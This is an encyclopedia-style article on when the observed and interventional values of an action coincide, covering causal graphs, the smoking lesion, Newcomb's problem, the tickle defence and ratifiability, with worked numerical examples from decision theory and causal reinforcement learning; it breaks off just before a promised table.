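# When observing an agent's action and intervening on it give the same value

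## Observing an action and intervening on it

In decision theory, statistics and machine learning, the value of an action is its expected outcome, which can mean either of two averages. The conditional value, E[R | A=a], is the average outcome in the cases where somebody took the action. The interventional value, E[R | do(A=a)], is the average outcome that would follow if something outside the action's usual causes fixed it, as when a coin toss decides who gets the pill in a drug trial. In these formulas, E is an average over cases, R is the outcome, A is the action, a is a particular choice, and do(·) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside.

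Observing an action and intervening on it can give very different values. People who have just seen a doctor are sicker, on average, than people who have not, but preventing them from seeing one would not make them healthier. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses this example to explain why a learner needs information about the effects of actions, not just correlations, to choose good ones. Philosophers have argued since about 1970 over which of the two values should guide a choice. Statisticians, and later computer scientists, worked out when a record of what people did is enough to learn what would happen if they were made to do it. The answers to these two questions turned out to be closely related.

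### Graphs, interventions and common causes

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a cycle. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Schulte and Poupart represent an intervention on an action by deleting every arrow into the action, giving the action its chosen value with probability 1, and leaving all other probabilities unchanged. The interventional value is then an ordinary average in the altered graph.

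Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains that do(a) marks a move to a new distribution, and warns against treating it as one more event to condition on, because the original distribution contains no such event. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the expected utility under do(a) without the do-sign, as E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention gave everyone the action a.

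Observing an action gives information about its causes, and so about anything else those causes affect. Intervening on the action does not, because the intervention determines the action in place of those causes. For an outcome that comes after the action, the gap between the two values comes from a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. A confounder is hidden if the learner does not observe it. Observing it helps because it can screen off the action from the outcome, meaning that the action gives no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows the confounder. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach built a general principle on this idea in 1956. As *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* restates it, if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause that screens one off from the other.

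An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest conditional value, while one who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effects, which here means the highest interventional value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, with efficacious acts, which bring one about. Both names cover families of theories, and Vassend points out that sophisticated versions of evidential decision theory often reach the causal theorist's answer because they condition on much more than the bare act. The probabilities in both theories are usually the agent's own degrees of belief, which Sjölander distinguishes from the true frequencies in a population. The example below assumes that the agent knows the frequencies and that its degrees of belief match them.

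### The smoking lesion

The standard test case is a medical Newcomb problem, in which a bodily condition causes both an act and a bad outcome, but the act does not cause the outcome. It is named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on the choice it expects.

Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which dates from May 1972, gives an early version of the medical case. A man deciding whether to smoke finds two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker thought it clear that the man should ask how probable it is that he would get cancer if he were to smoke, and should ignore the conditional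 probability of cancer given that he smokes. He wrote that when an act is merely evidence of a desirable state, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform it.

Most later versions drop the man's uncertainty. In them, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. Sjölander's own version leaves open that it might. The version on the discussion forum LessWrong adds that the agent prefers to smoke whether or not they have cancer.

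Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, half of the people with the lesion and 5% of the people without it get cancer. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Abstainers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (200 people) | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
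| No lesion (800 people) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

The bottom row gives the conditional probabilities. P(cancer | smoke) is 88/320, or 0.275, and P(cancer | abstain) is 52/680, or about 0.076. Smokers have the much higher rate because half of them have the lesion, compared with 6% of abstainers. The upper rows show that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, since half of the people with the lesion and one in twenty of those without it get cancer, whether or not they smoke.

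If an intervention makes everybody smoke, it deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking and changes nothing else. So 200 people still have the lesion, and 100 of them get cancer, along with 40 of the other 800. Making everybody abstain gives the same 140 cases, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(abstain)) are both 0.14.

To turn this into a decision, let smoking be worth +1 and cancer −10.

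| | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 − 10 × 0.275 = −1.75 | 1 − 10 × 0.14 = −0.4 |
| Abstain | −10 × 0.076 = −0.76 | −10 × 0.14 = −1.4 |

An agent who goes by the conditional values abstains, and one who goes by the interventional values smokes. The source of the disagreement is easier to see if one splits both values by lesion status, l:

E[R | A=a] = Σ P(l | a) × E[R | a, l]

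E[R | do(A=a)] = Σ P(l) × E[R | a, l]

Both values average the same utilities but weight them differently. Smoking is worth −4 to someone with the lesion and +0.5 to someone without it, while abstaining is worth −5 and −0.5. The interventional value uses weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for both acts. The conditional value uses 0.5 and 0.5 for smoking, but about 0.06 and 0.94 for abstaining. Smoking is better by 1 in each group, so abstaining can't come out ahead if both acts use the same weights. It has the higher conditional value only because the weights change from one act to the other. Brian Skyrms built a version of causal decision theory on the fixed-weight formula in the early 1980s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the agent calculates an act's expected utility for each possible state of the factors outside the agent's influence, then averages over those states using their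 unconditional probabilities.

These figures describe a population and may not describe a person who is deliberating. Sjölander notes that if everyone chose by evidential or causal decision theory, and the lesion affected neither their theory nor their beliefs, then the lesion could not affect who smokes. Defenders of evidential decision theory make a related argument, called the tickle defence, that once an agent knows its own desires and beliefs, its act is no longer correlated with the hidden cause.

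### Whose choices the data record

A learner usually has to estimate these values from a record of past behaviour, so it matters who produced the record. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the logging policy is the one that produced the actions in a dataset. An online learner acts in its environment and learns from the results, while an offline learner learns from a fixed dataset, often a record of somebody else's choices.

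Schulte and Poupart illustrate the difference with a hockey player and a coach. The player and the opposing goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2, independently of each other. The player shoots only when close to the goal and healthy, and scores only when close and healthy with an unfit goalkeeper. A coach who logs positions and shots, but not health, will find that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach then orders a shot from close range regardless of health, the chance of a goal is 1/4, because the shot no longer indicates a healthy player. For the player, who knows their own health, the two probabilities are equal. When a healthy player is near the goal, the chance of a goal is 1/2 whether one observes the shot or orders it.

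The coach cannot carry out the player's rule, because it depends on something the coach cannot see. Schulte and Poupart (2025) make this the central test in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the later journal version of their argument. They hold that conditional probabilities are causal when the learner could itself carry out the policy that generated the data.

A prediction can be unconfounded even when some variables are hidden. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) considers a robot arm that handles blocks of unknown mass and friction. If the arm's controller used only the recorded history, then, given that history, its choice to push rather than grasp reveals nothing more about a block's mass, though the block's response reveals a lot. The unknown mass makes the prediction of that response less certain but does not confound it. The prediction would be confounded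 if the controller also used an unrecorded fact that affects the block's response.

Observing an action and intervening on it can give different values even when the records include a variable called the state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a shop whose records include the stock level but omit human errors that affect both the manager's orders and the profit. On days when the shelves are empty and the manager orders nothing, the average recorded profit is 0.1. If an outside rule prevented orders when the shelves were empty, the average profit on those days would be 0.82.

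### Equality and recoverability

The interventional value can sometimes be computed from the data even when it differs from the observational value. In the smoking example, observing smoking gives a value of −1.75 and intervening to make the agent smoke gives −0.4. Someone with the full table can calculate the interventional value by weighting the cancer rate within each lesion group by the size of the group.

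The same cancer rate can be calculated from records that omit the lesion but include each person's propensity, the probability of that person's choice given what the chooser responded to. Among the 320 smokers, 160 chose with propensity 0.8 and 160 with propensity 0.2. If each person in the first group is counted 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each in the second 1/0.2 = 5 times, the groups become 200 and 800, which match the proportions in the whole population. Their 80 and 8 cancers become 100 and 40, which again gives 140 in 1,000.

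If neither the lesion nor the propensities are known, only the bottom row of the table is available, and it does not determine whether smoking causes cancer. The same row would appear if there were no lesion and smoking itself raised the risk of cancer from 0.076 to 0.275. Distinguishing the two cases requires an assumption from outside the data. The same is true of sequential decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers the case where a logging policy depends on a hidden confounder and the observed transitions between states differ from the interventional ones. It shows that added assumptions can still make the interventional transitions computable.

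Even a complete record of the confounder may not help. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Treatment 0 cures patients younger than 0.4; suppose treatment 1 cures those younger than 0.3. Given to everyone, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 would cure 30%. In the clinic's records, treatment 0 cures nobody, since only the oldest fifth receive it, and treatment 1 cures 37.5%. Adding age to the records does not correct the ranking, because no patient younger than 0.8 received treatment 0. The clinic violates positivity, the requirement that every action to be evaluated had some chance of being taken in each situation considered. Yang and colleagues treat positivity as a separate requirement because the two values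 may be equal in principle even for an action about which the data contain no evidence.

Where positivity holds, four conditions let a learner get interventional values from data.

- Full observability: the learner sees the complete state of the environment, so no common cause of action and outcome stays hidden.
- Sequential ignorability: at each step, given the recorded history, the action is independent of the outcomes that each course of action would produce.
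- Known choice probabilities: the data include the propensity of every action under the logging policy.
- Action sufficiency: the learner observes every direct cause of the action.

Knowing the choice probabilities lets a learner recover the interventional value by reweighting, though the raw averages can be as misleading as before. The other three conditions make the observational and interventional values equal, provided the learner conditions on the state, the history or the observed causes. Full observability is more than a learner needs. In the hockey example, the goalkeeper's health affects the score but not the decision to shoot, so a coach who knew the player's health would not need to know the goalkeeper's.

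## Whether knowing one's motives removes the correlation (from 1969)

In the smoking lesion case, nobody can see the lesion, but a person deciding whether to smoke knows how much they want a cigarette, while a researcher counting smokers does not. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, someone who has already noticed that desire learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. This argument is the tickle defence, which the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s to defend evidential decision theory against the medical cases.

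### From two boxes to medical cases

Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Eells's book says that most philosophers knew decision theory in this version when Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that turns out better whatever the state of the world.

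In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the case of a predictor that is right nine times in ten. The conditional value of taking one box is 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. The conditional value of taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. Taking both boxes still dominates, because it yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor did.

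Newcomb's problem was inconclusive as an argument against evidential decision theory, because many people think that taking one box is right. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". The medical cases looked more decisive. They don't need a mysteriously accurate predictor, and *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers usually take them to show that causal decision theory is superior. In its example, taken from a 1991 paper by Price, a bodily state that precedes migraine also makes people eat chocolate. A migraine sufferer who loves chocolate gains nothing by giving it up, yet eating it is a sign that a migraine is coming. The smoking case draws on a suggestion the statistician R. A. Fisher made in the 1950s, that genes might explain the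 link between smoking and lung cancer. *Rational Decision Theory (1983)*, a dissertation on causal decision theory, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's problem among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

Nozick's paper already contained a case of this kind. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One died of an inherited disease and also carried a heritable tendency to choose an intellectual life. The son prefers an academic career to professional sport, but choosing it would be a sign that he has inherited the disease. Nozick admitted in a footnote that the example was not fully satisfactory, because preferring the academic life should be as strong a sign of the tendency as choosing it. He thought a better example would need a tendency detectable from a person's decisions or their parents' genes, but not from their preferences. He was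 unsure how to work out the details coherently.

### The argument

In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells (1982) developed Nozick's worry into a general defence, in reply to Lewis and Brian Skyrms, who had used Newcomb's problem and similar cases to argue for causal decision theory. Eells's first premise, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, is that the hidden common cause makes a rational person act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best when the person evaluates the options. The agent must also believe that the cause works this way.

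The second premise is that the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a proposition describing them a metatickle, to distinguish it from a simple tickle, which is a sensation. Huttegger's example of a simple tickle is a feeling in the left little finger that occurs exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Someone who feels it already knows the box is full, so choosing one box gives no further evidence. Few people have such a sensation, but Eells held that any sufficiently sophisticated decision-maker has a metatickle.

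The conclusion follows by a short calculation. Let t be what the agent knows about its motives and l its lesion status. If the lesion affects the act only through those motives, then people with the same motives are equally likely to smoke whether or not they have the lesion:

P(a | t, l) = P(a | t)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the lesion once the agent also takes the act into account:

P(l | a, t) = P(l | t) × P(a | t, l) / P(a | t) = P(l | t)

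The act therefore leaves the probability of the lesion where it was. If the motives have no separate effect on the outcome, the conditional value becomes

E[R | A=a, t] = Σ P(l | t) × E[R | a, l]

The weights are now the same for both acts. Intervening on the act would not change them, so the value calculated with them is also the interventional value for people with those motives.

Jeffrey's version, published in 1981, does not rely on a common cause. Jeffrey observed that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those they started with. An act may be evidence about the state of the world when deliberation begins, but by the end the agent knows the attitudes from which it will act, and the act provides no further evidence. Huttegger objects that neither philosopher explained how an agent arrives at these final attitudes, which later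 models of deliberation were meant to explain.

The argument also needs some variation in behaviour that motives do not explain. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, summarises Eells as holding that a rational agent's choices are determined entirely by its beliefs, desires and deliberation. An agent who knew all of these perfectly could work out what it was going to do. The other act would then have probability zero, so its conditional value would be undefined. The positivity requirement, applied to the agent's own options, rules this out. The agent must therefore know enough about its motives to screen off the lesion, but not so much that only one act remains possible.

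### The smoking case with a tickle

We can add a tickle to the smoking example from the previous section without changing its other figures. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel a craving, compared with 10% of people without it. Of those who feel the craving, 87.5% smoke, and of those who don't, 12.5% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. People with the lesion then smoke at a rate of 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, and people without it at a rate of 0.2, as before. The figures below are for a population of 4,000, which makes every count a whole number.

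| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Abstainers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickle (1,040 people) | 910 | 329 | 130 | 47 |
| No tickle (2,960 people) | 370 | 23 | 2,590 | 161 |
| Everyone (4,000 people) | 1,280 | 352 | 2,720 | 208 |

The bottom row shows the same misleading correlation as before, but it disappears within each of the upper rows. Among people with the tickle, the rate is 0.362 for both smokers (329/910) and abstainers (47/130). Among people without the tickle, it is 0.062 for both groups.

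With smoking worth +1 and cancer −10, someone who feels the tickle has an expected value of −2.62 from smoking and −3.62 from abstaining. For someone who does not, the values are 0.38 and −0.62. Smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining in both groups, so an evidentialist who knows which group they are in smokes. Feeling the tickle raises the probability of cancer from 0.14 to 0.362, but the person learns this before deciding, and abstaining doesn't lower it.

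The two values agree because the agent observes what its choice depends on. It does not need to observe the lesion, and it is still quite uncertain whether it has the lesion, since 69% of people with the tickle do.

### Imperfect introspection

As Armendt summarizes it, the second premise requires the agent to be fully aware, "or fully-enough aware", of its beliefs and desires. The smoking example shows how much awareness "enough" can require. Suppose the agent reads its tickle correctly only 80% of the time, whether or not the tickle is present, while its choice still depends on the tickle itself. The cancer risks are then as follows.

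| Agent's reading | Risk given smoking | Risk given abstaining | Risk if an intervention sets the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickle | 0.334 | 0.112 | 0.237 |
| No tickle | 0.176 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

After a positive reading, the conditional value of smoking is 1 − 10 × 0.334 = −2.34, compared with −1.12 for abstaining. The interventional values are −1.37 for smoking and −2.37 for abstaining. Evidential decision theory therefore still recommends abstaining, and causal decision theory still recommends smoking. After a negative reading, evidential decision theory also recommends abstaining, but by a narrower margin (−0.66 for abstaining and −0.76 for smoking).

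The correlation returns because the act is now evidence about whether the reading was right. Of the 4,000 people, 1,424 read themselves as having the tickle, and 622 of those abstain. Of these abstainers, 518 have no tickle. So an agent that reads itself as having the tickle but finds itself abstaining has good reason to think that the reading was wrong and that it probably doesn't have the lesion.

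In this example, an evidentialist abstains whenever smoking goes with an extra cancer risk of more than 0.1. After a positive reading, the extra risk falls below that level only when the agent's accuracy exceeds about 97%, but after a negative reading, 82% is enough. Other numbers would give other thresholds, but moderately good self-knowledge does not guarantee that the two theories agree.

Lewis made the general objection in his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*. He conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, and such people may not know how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argued against the defence in their 1983 article *Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong*. When a 1985 collection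 reprinted the article, Jackson added a postscript on the metatickle version, and Eells replied in the same volume.

Eells acknowledged the problem. Huttegger notes that Eells's book tries to distinguish conscious from unconscious beliefs. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) quotes Eells as accepting that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents as well.

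A defender can also question the set-up of the noisy example, in which people misread their craving but act on the real one. Suppose instead that the agent calculates what to do, using its own reading of how strong its desire is. Its choice then depends on that reading, even when the reading is wrong. Among people with the same reading, smoking is no longer a sign of the tickle, or of the lesion behind it, and the two values agree again. The agent needs to know the inputs to its choice, and it may know them even if it is wrong about its desire. Lewis's objection applies to people whose real desires influence their actions other than through their calculations.

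### Causes that bypass desire

The first premise can fail even when the agent's self-knowledge is perfect. Suppose that the lesion produces the tickle as before but also gives the hand a slight push towards the cigarette packet. Among people who feel the tickle, 95% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 87.5% of those without it. In the population of 4,000, 964 people with the tickle smoke, and 356 of them get cancer. Another 76 people with the tickle abstain, and 20 of them get cancer. The difference between the two cancer rates, 0.369 and 0.263, exceeds 0.1, so an evidentialist who knows for certain that they have the tickle abstains again. The original disagreement therefore returns, even though the push changes the behaviour of fewer than one carrier in ten.

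Armendt presses this objection with a case that Jeffrey credited to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but they think so much alike that each expects the other to make the same choice. If they choose alike because their beliefs and desires are alike, then a prisoner who already knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the other prisoner from his choice, and evidential decision theory recommends confessing. In van Fraassen's version, each prisoner may also fail to do what he has chosen, and these failures are correlated. A prisoner who decides to confess but finds himself keeping silent then has evidence that the other is keeping silent too. Knowing his motives does not remove this evidence, because they did not cause the failure.

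To handle such cases, the defence needs a further premise about slips. Armendt calls one suitable condition symmetric fallibility. Let m be the agent's beliefs and desires, and let s be the state of the world that the agent cares about. For two acts a and b, the condition is

P(does a, chose b | m, s) = P(does b, chose a | m, s)

If slips into an act exactly offset slips out of it in each state, the probability of doing a in that state equals the probability of choosing a, and the act carries the same information as the choice. If the choice carries no information beyond the agent's motives, neither does the act. The slips of van Fraassen's prisoners don't balance in this way, because when the other prisoner confesses, slips towards confessing are more common than slips away from it.

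Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended a similar condition in 1986. They argued that someone who expects their act to match the outcome regardless of what they decide does not face a problem of rational decision. They allowed that causal decision theory does better when the mismatch is only partial, but held that the standards of rational choice apply less fully in those cases. Armendt agrees about an agent who can only end up doing one thing. In other cases, he thinks that rational choice still applies and that evidential decision theory gives bad advice. The smoking example supports Armendt. One in twenty of the people with both the lesion and the tickle abstains despite the push, so the decision still makes a difference, and the evidential verdict is wrong by the causal theorist's standard.

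It's unclear how often slips are correlated in this way. Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is plausible. A stroke might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision, but it's hard to see why the other prisoner would have one at the same moment. Lesions and drugs that affect movement as well as desire are easier to imagine.

In Sobel's own counterexample, the agent is unaware of what causes the action. A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly certain that the vendor has sold out. They also believe that the cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn to buy. They believe that they will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if this signal influences them. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, but it would not cause there to be any. Given these beliefs, it is sensible to stay seated.

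Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that continued self-monitoring would eventually remove the correlation between going and popcorn, but he argues that the agent would still go. Evidential decision theory favours going at the outset. The agent notices this inclination and takes it as a sign of popcorn, and each further round of calculation strengthens the conviction. The conditional and interventional values end up equal, but at an unjustified probability of popcorn, because the inclination came from the calculation and not from the screen. The smoking case hides this danger because smoking dominates, so a mistaken probability does no harm. Going for popcorn does not dominate staying, so equal values are not enough, and the agent must also have drawn the right conclusion from its own motives.

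### Whether the frequencies apply to someone who knows them

Some evidentialists have questioned the correlation itself. Few of the smokers in the table had read about the lesion and used a decision theory to decide whether to smoke. *Egan and Agents* reports that Price doubts a chocolate lover who refrains can rationally expect, on that basis, to be free of migraine. If the chocolate lover refrains as a result of reasoning about migraine statistics, the restraint was not caused by the absence of a craving, so it is not evidence of health.

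The forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* splits this question into how accurately a study describes the people in it and how well those people represent future agents who know about the study when they act. Only an agent who trusts the study on both counts should treat their own act as evidence in the way the study's frequencies suggest.

Knowing why one acts can reverse the evidence an action provides, as well as remove it. The essay's example is a game with two buttons, in which carriers of one gene live to 100 and carriers of another die at 40 on average. A reliable predictor reports that people who press button A have the good gene. In one variant, 90% of the good gene's carriers press A without thinking, while 10% of the bad gene's carriers press A because they have reasoned that it would be a good sign. Pressing A is then evidence that a stranger has the good gene, but evidence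 of the bad gene for someone who pressed it for that reason.

The essay nevertheless rejects the tickle defence. If the problem stipulates that the correlation holds for people who reason as the agent does, the agent's reasons are as good a sign of the gene as the act is, and reflection will not remove the correlation. If the problem allows for reasons that break the correlation, it is a different problem, and the defence establishes nothing that was in doubt. This argument is persuasive about the first case but underrates the second. It is a strong assumption that the frequencies hold among well-informed deliberators with identical motives, and the usual story about a lesion and a population of smokers gives no grounds for it.

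The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory on this narrower ground in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He argues that a realistic lesion would work through desire, as addictive drugs do when they act on the brain's reward pathway, and that a realistic smoker knows enough about their present desires and beliefs. If both premises hold, evidential decision theory tells the smoker to smoke, and the medical case is no longer a counterexample. Near-certainty of the premises is often enough, and Ahmed calculates how confident the agent has to be. This reply does not help Lewis's partly rational agent, but it means that critics have to describe a believable case in which one of the premises fails.

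### What follows for Newcomb's problem

Eells's argument applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to medical cases. A predictor who is right nine times in ten must be detecting some trait of the agent, and that trait presumably also influences the choice. If it does so only through beliefs and desires that the agent knows she has, the choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains. Let p be the probability, given those beliefs and desires, that the box contains the million. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so evidential decision theory would recommend taking both.

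Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result because they regarded two-boxing as correct and wanted to reach it without adding causal notions to decision theory. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* lists Price's work of 1986 and a 2004 paper by Burgess among other attempts to reconcile evidential decision theory with two-boxing. Causal decision theorists agree with the recommendation but dislike the way it is reached. Armendt notes that causal decision theory would be unnecessary if the defence always worked.

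Evidentialists who favour one-boxing, such as Paul Horwich, can't welcome a fully general metatickle defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Horwich's 1987 book as a case for taking one box, and Huttegger counts Horwich's 1985 article among the works that exposed gaps and hidden assumptions in the metatickle argument. These positions are consistent because the gaps allow the choice in Newcomb's problem to remain evidence.

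Ahmed also takes one box, so he needs the defence to succeed for lesions and fail for predictors. He thinks the difference depends on where the similarity or common cause operates. A lesion affects what the agent wants before deliberation begins. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may resemble each other in how they reason or carry out decisions, and knowing one's desires does not screen off that resemblance. In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Let q be the probability that Bob does whatever Alice does. Leaving the money is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking it is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it has the higher conditional value when q exceeds 50.05%, which requires only a slight similarity in reasoning.

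This boundary depends on what the hidden cause does, not on whether it is medical. A lesion that made people more inclined to reason as evidentialists would put the smoker in Alice's position, and a predictor who relied entirely on the agent's conscious desires would put the box-chooser in the ordinary smoker's position. Price draws a similar line. By 2011 he recommended one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, and held that evidentialists should agree with causal theorists in more realistic ones. On his account, causal beliefs are partly defined by how they constrain an agent's conditional probabilities, so causation itself is strange in the supernatural cases.

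Wells describes a case where the agent knows the relevant cause. An observer fills the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes, and blue-eyed people tend to take one box. To someone who doesn't know the agent's eye colour, one-boxing is evidence of blue eyes and hence of the million. The agent knows their own eye colour, so under evidential decision theory they should take both boxes. If the observer used a brain scan instead, the agent would not know the result, and the choice would be evidence again.

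Evidentialists may even pay to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. In another of Wells's cases, the agent can look inside it for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, and so expects the predictor to have left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidentialist will pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between the $900,000 they expect without looking and the $101,000 they expect if they look. A causal decision theorist looks and takes both boxes.

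Even if the tickle defence succeeded completely, some objections to evidential decision theory would remain. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red flash leaves him 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, his confidence falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%, because the flash may be red only because he paid in the first round. Evidential decision theory therefore tells him to pay, though paying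 doesn't affect whether he is tortured. The case involves no lesion or predictor, and the result would be the same even if John knew his own desires perfectly. The calculation does, however, rely on a disputed view of how people should form beliefs when they don't know what time it is.

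## Deliberation and knowledge of one's own choice probabilities (from 1984)

People deciding what to do can notice which way they are leaning as well as what they want. Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, based a new version of the tickle defence on these inclinations. As Sobel describes the process, the agent calculates the conditional value of each act and leans towards one of them. She then treats the leaning as new evidence, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who notices she is leaning towards one box infers that the predictor probably foresaw this and filled the box, and she starts to wonder why she should leave the $1,000 behind. Eells maintained that by the end, her act would give her no further evidence about anything it didn't cause.

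### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's version of the idea was to judge an act from the standpoint of someone who has already decided on it. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent finally decides on it, no other act has a higher conditional value. If a* is the decision to do a, then a is ratifiable when, for every alternative b,

E[R | A=a, a*] ≥ E[R | A=b, a*]

Jeffrey applied this to the two like-minded prisoners. Each serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. The conditional values alone favour silence, at about −1 against −4 for confessing. But a prisoner who has decided to confess expects that the other has too, so if he stayed silent despite his decision, he would expect to serve ten years instead of four. One who has decided on silence expects the other to stay silent and would expect to avoid a year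 in prison by confessing after all, so only confessing is ratifiable.

The test depends on what would cause a slip between decision and act. In van Fraassen's version of the case, where the prisoners' slips are correlated, silence becomes ratifiable and confessing does not. Jeffrey endorsed ratifiability in 1981 but conceded by 1983 that it fails here. Sobel finds the same fault in the popcorn case. Someone who had decided to stay seated but went anyway would suspect that the hidden signal was the cause, so staying is not ratifiable, although it is the sensible choice.

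Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability without slips, calling an act ratifiable if it has the highest interventional value once the agent has taken into account the news that she will do it. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the news that she will take one box makes one-boxing worth $900,000 and two-boxing worth $901,000. The news that she will take both boxes makes one-boxing worth $100,000 and two-boxing worth $101,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act. But to calculate these values, she must know which facts her act can't influence. Jeffrey had hoped to do without that causal judgement, and anyone who has made it can simply choose the act with the highest interventional value.

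### Revising the probability of an act

In 1982 Skyrms had asked whether step-by-step deliberation would really lead an evidentialist to take both boxes. Let x be the probability the agent gives to taking both, and let V(one) and V(both) be the current conditional values of the two acts. As Huttegger states Skyrms's update rule,

dx/dt is positive if V(both) > V(one), negative if V(both) < V(one), and zero if they are equal.

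Let g be the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. With the usual prizes, V(one) − V(both) = $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher value whenever g exceeds 0.001. If deliberation leaves g unchanged, the agent ends up taking one box.

To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that g shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. Suppose g = 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly divided. From there she moves towards taking one box until x is about 0.0003. At that point g is 0.001, the two acts tie, and deliberation stops. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. She is almost sure to take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she starts more than 99.97% sure of it. *Dynamic Deliberation*,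 an essay on Skyrms's work, interprets a state of indecision like this as the best estimate of what the agent would do if someone forced her to choose.

Eells's 1984 reply added an urgency to act, which makes an agent avoid indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not among the preferences that evidential decision theory uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear whether urgency alone would favour two-boxing.

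Huttegger keeps Skyrms's update rule but changes what makes g shrink. In this model the agent keeps learning about her inclinations even when the acts tie, so the two conditional probabilities of the million continue to move towards each other. Once they meet, they stay equal. In each round of the simple version shown in the table below, the agent multiplies her odds of taking both boxes by e^d, where d is V(both) − V(one) in millions of dollars, and then halves g.

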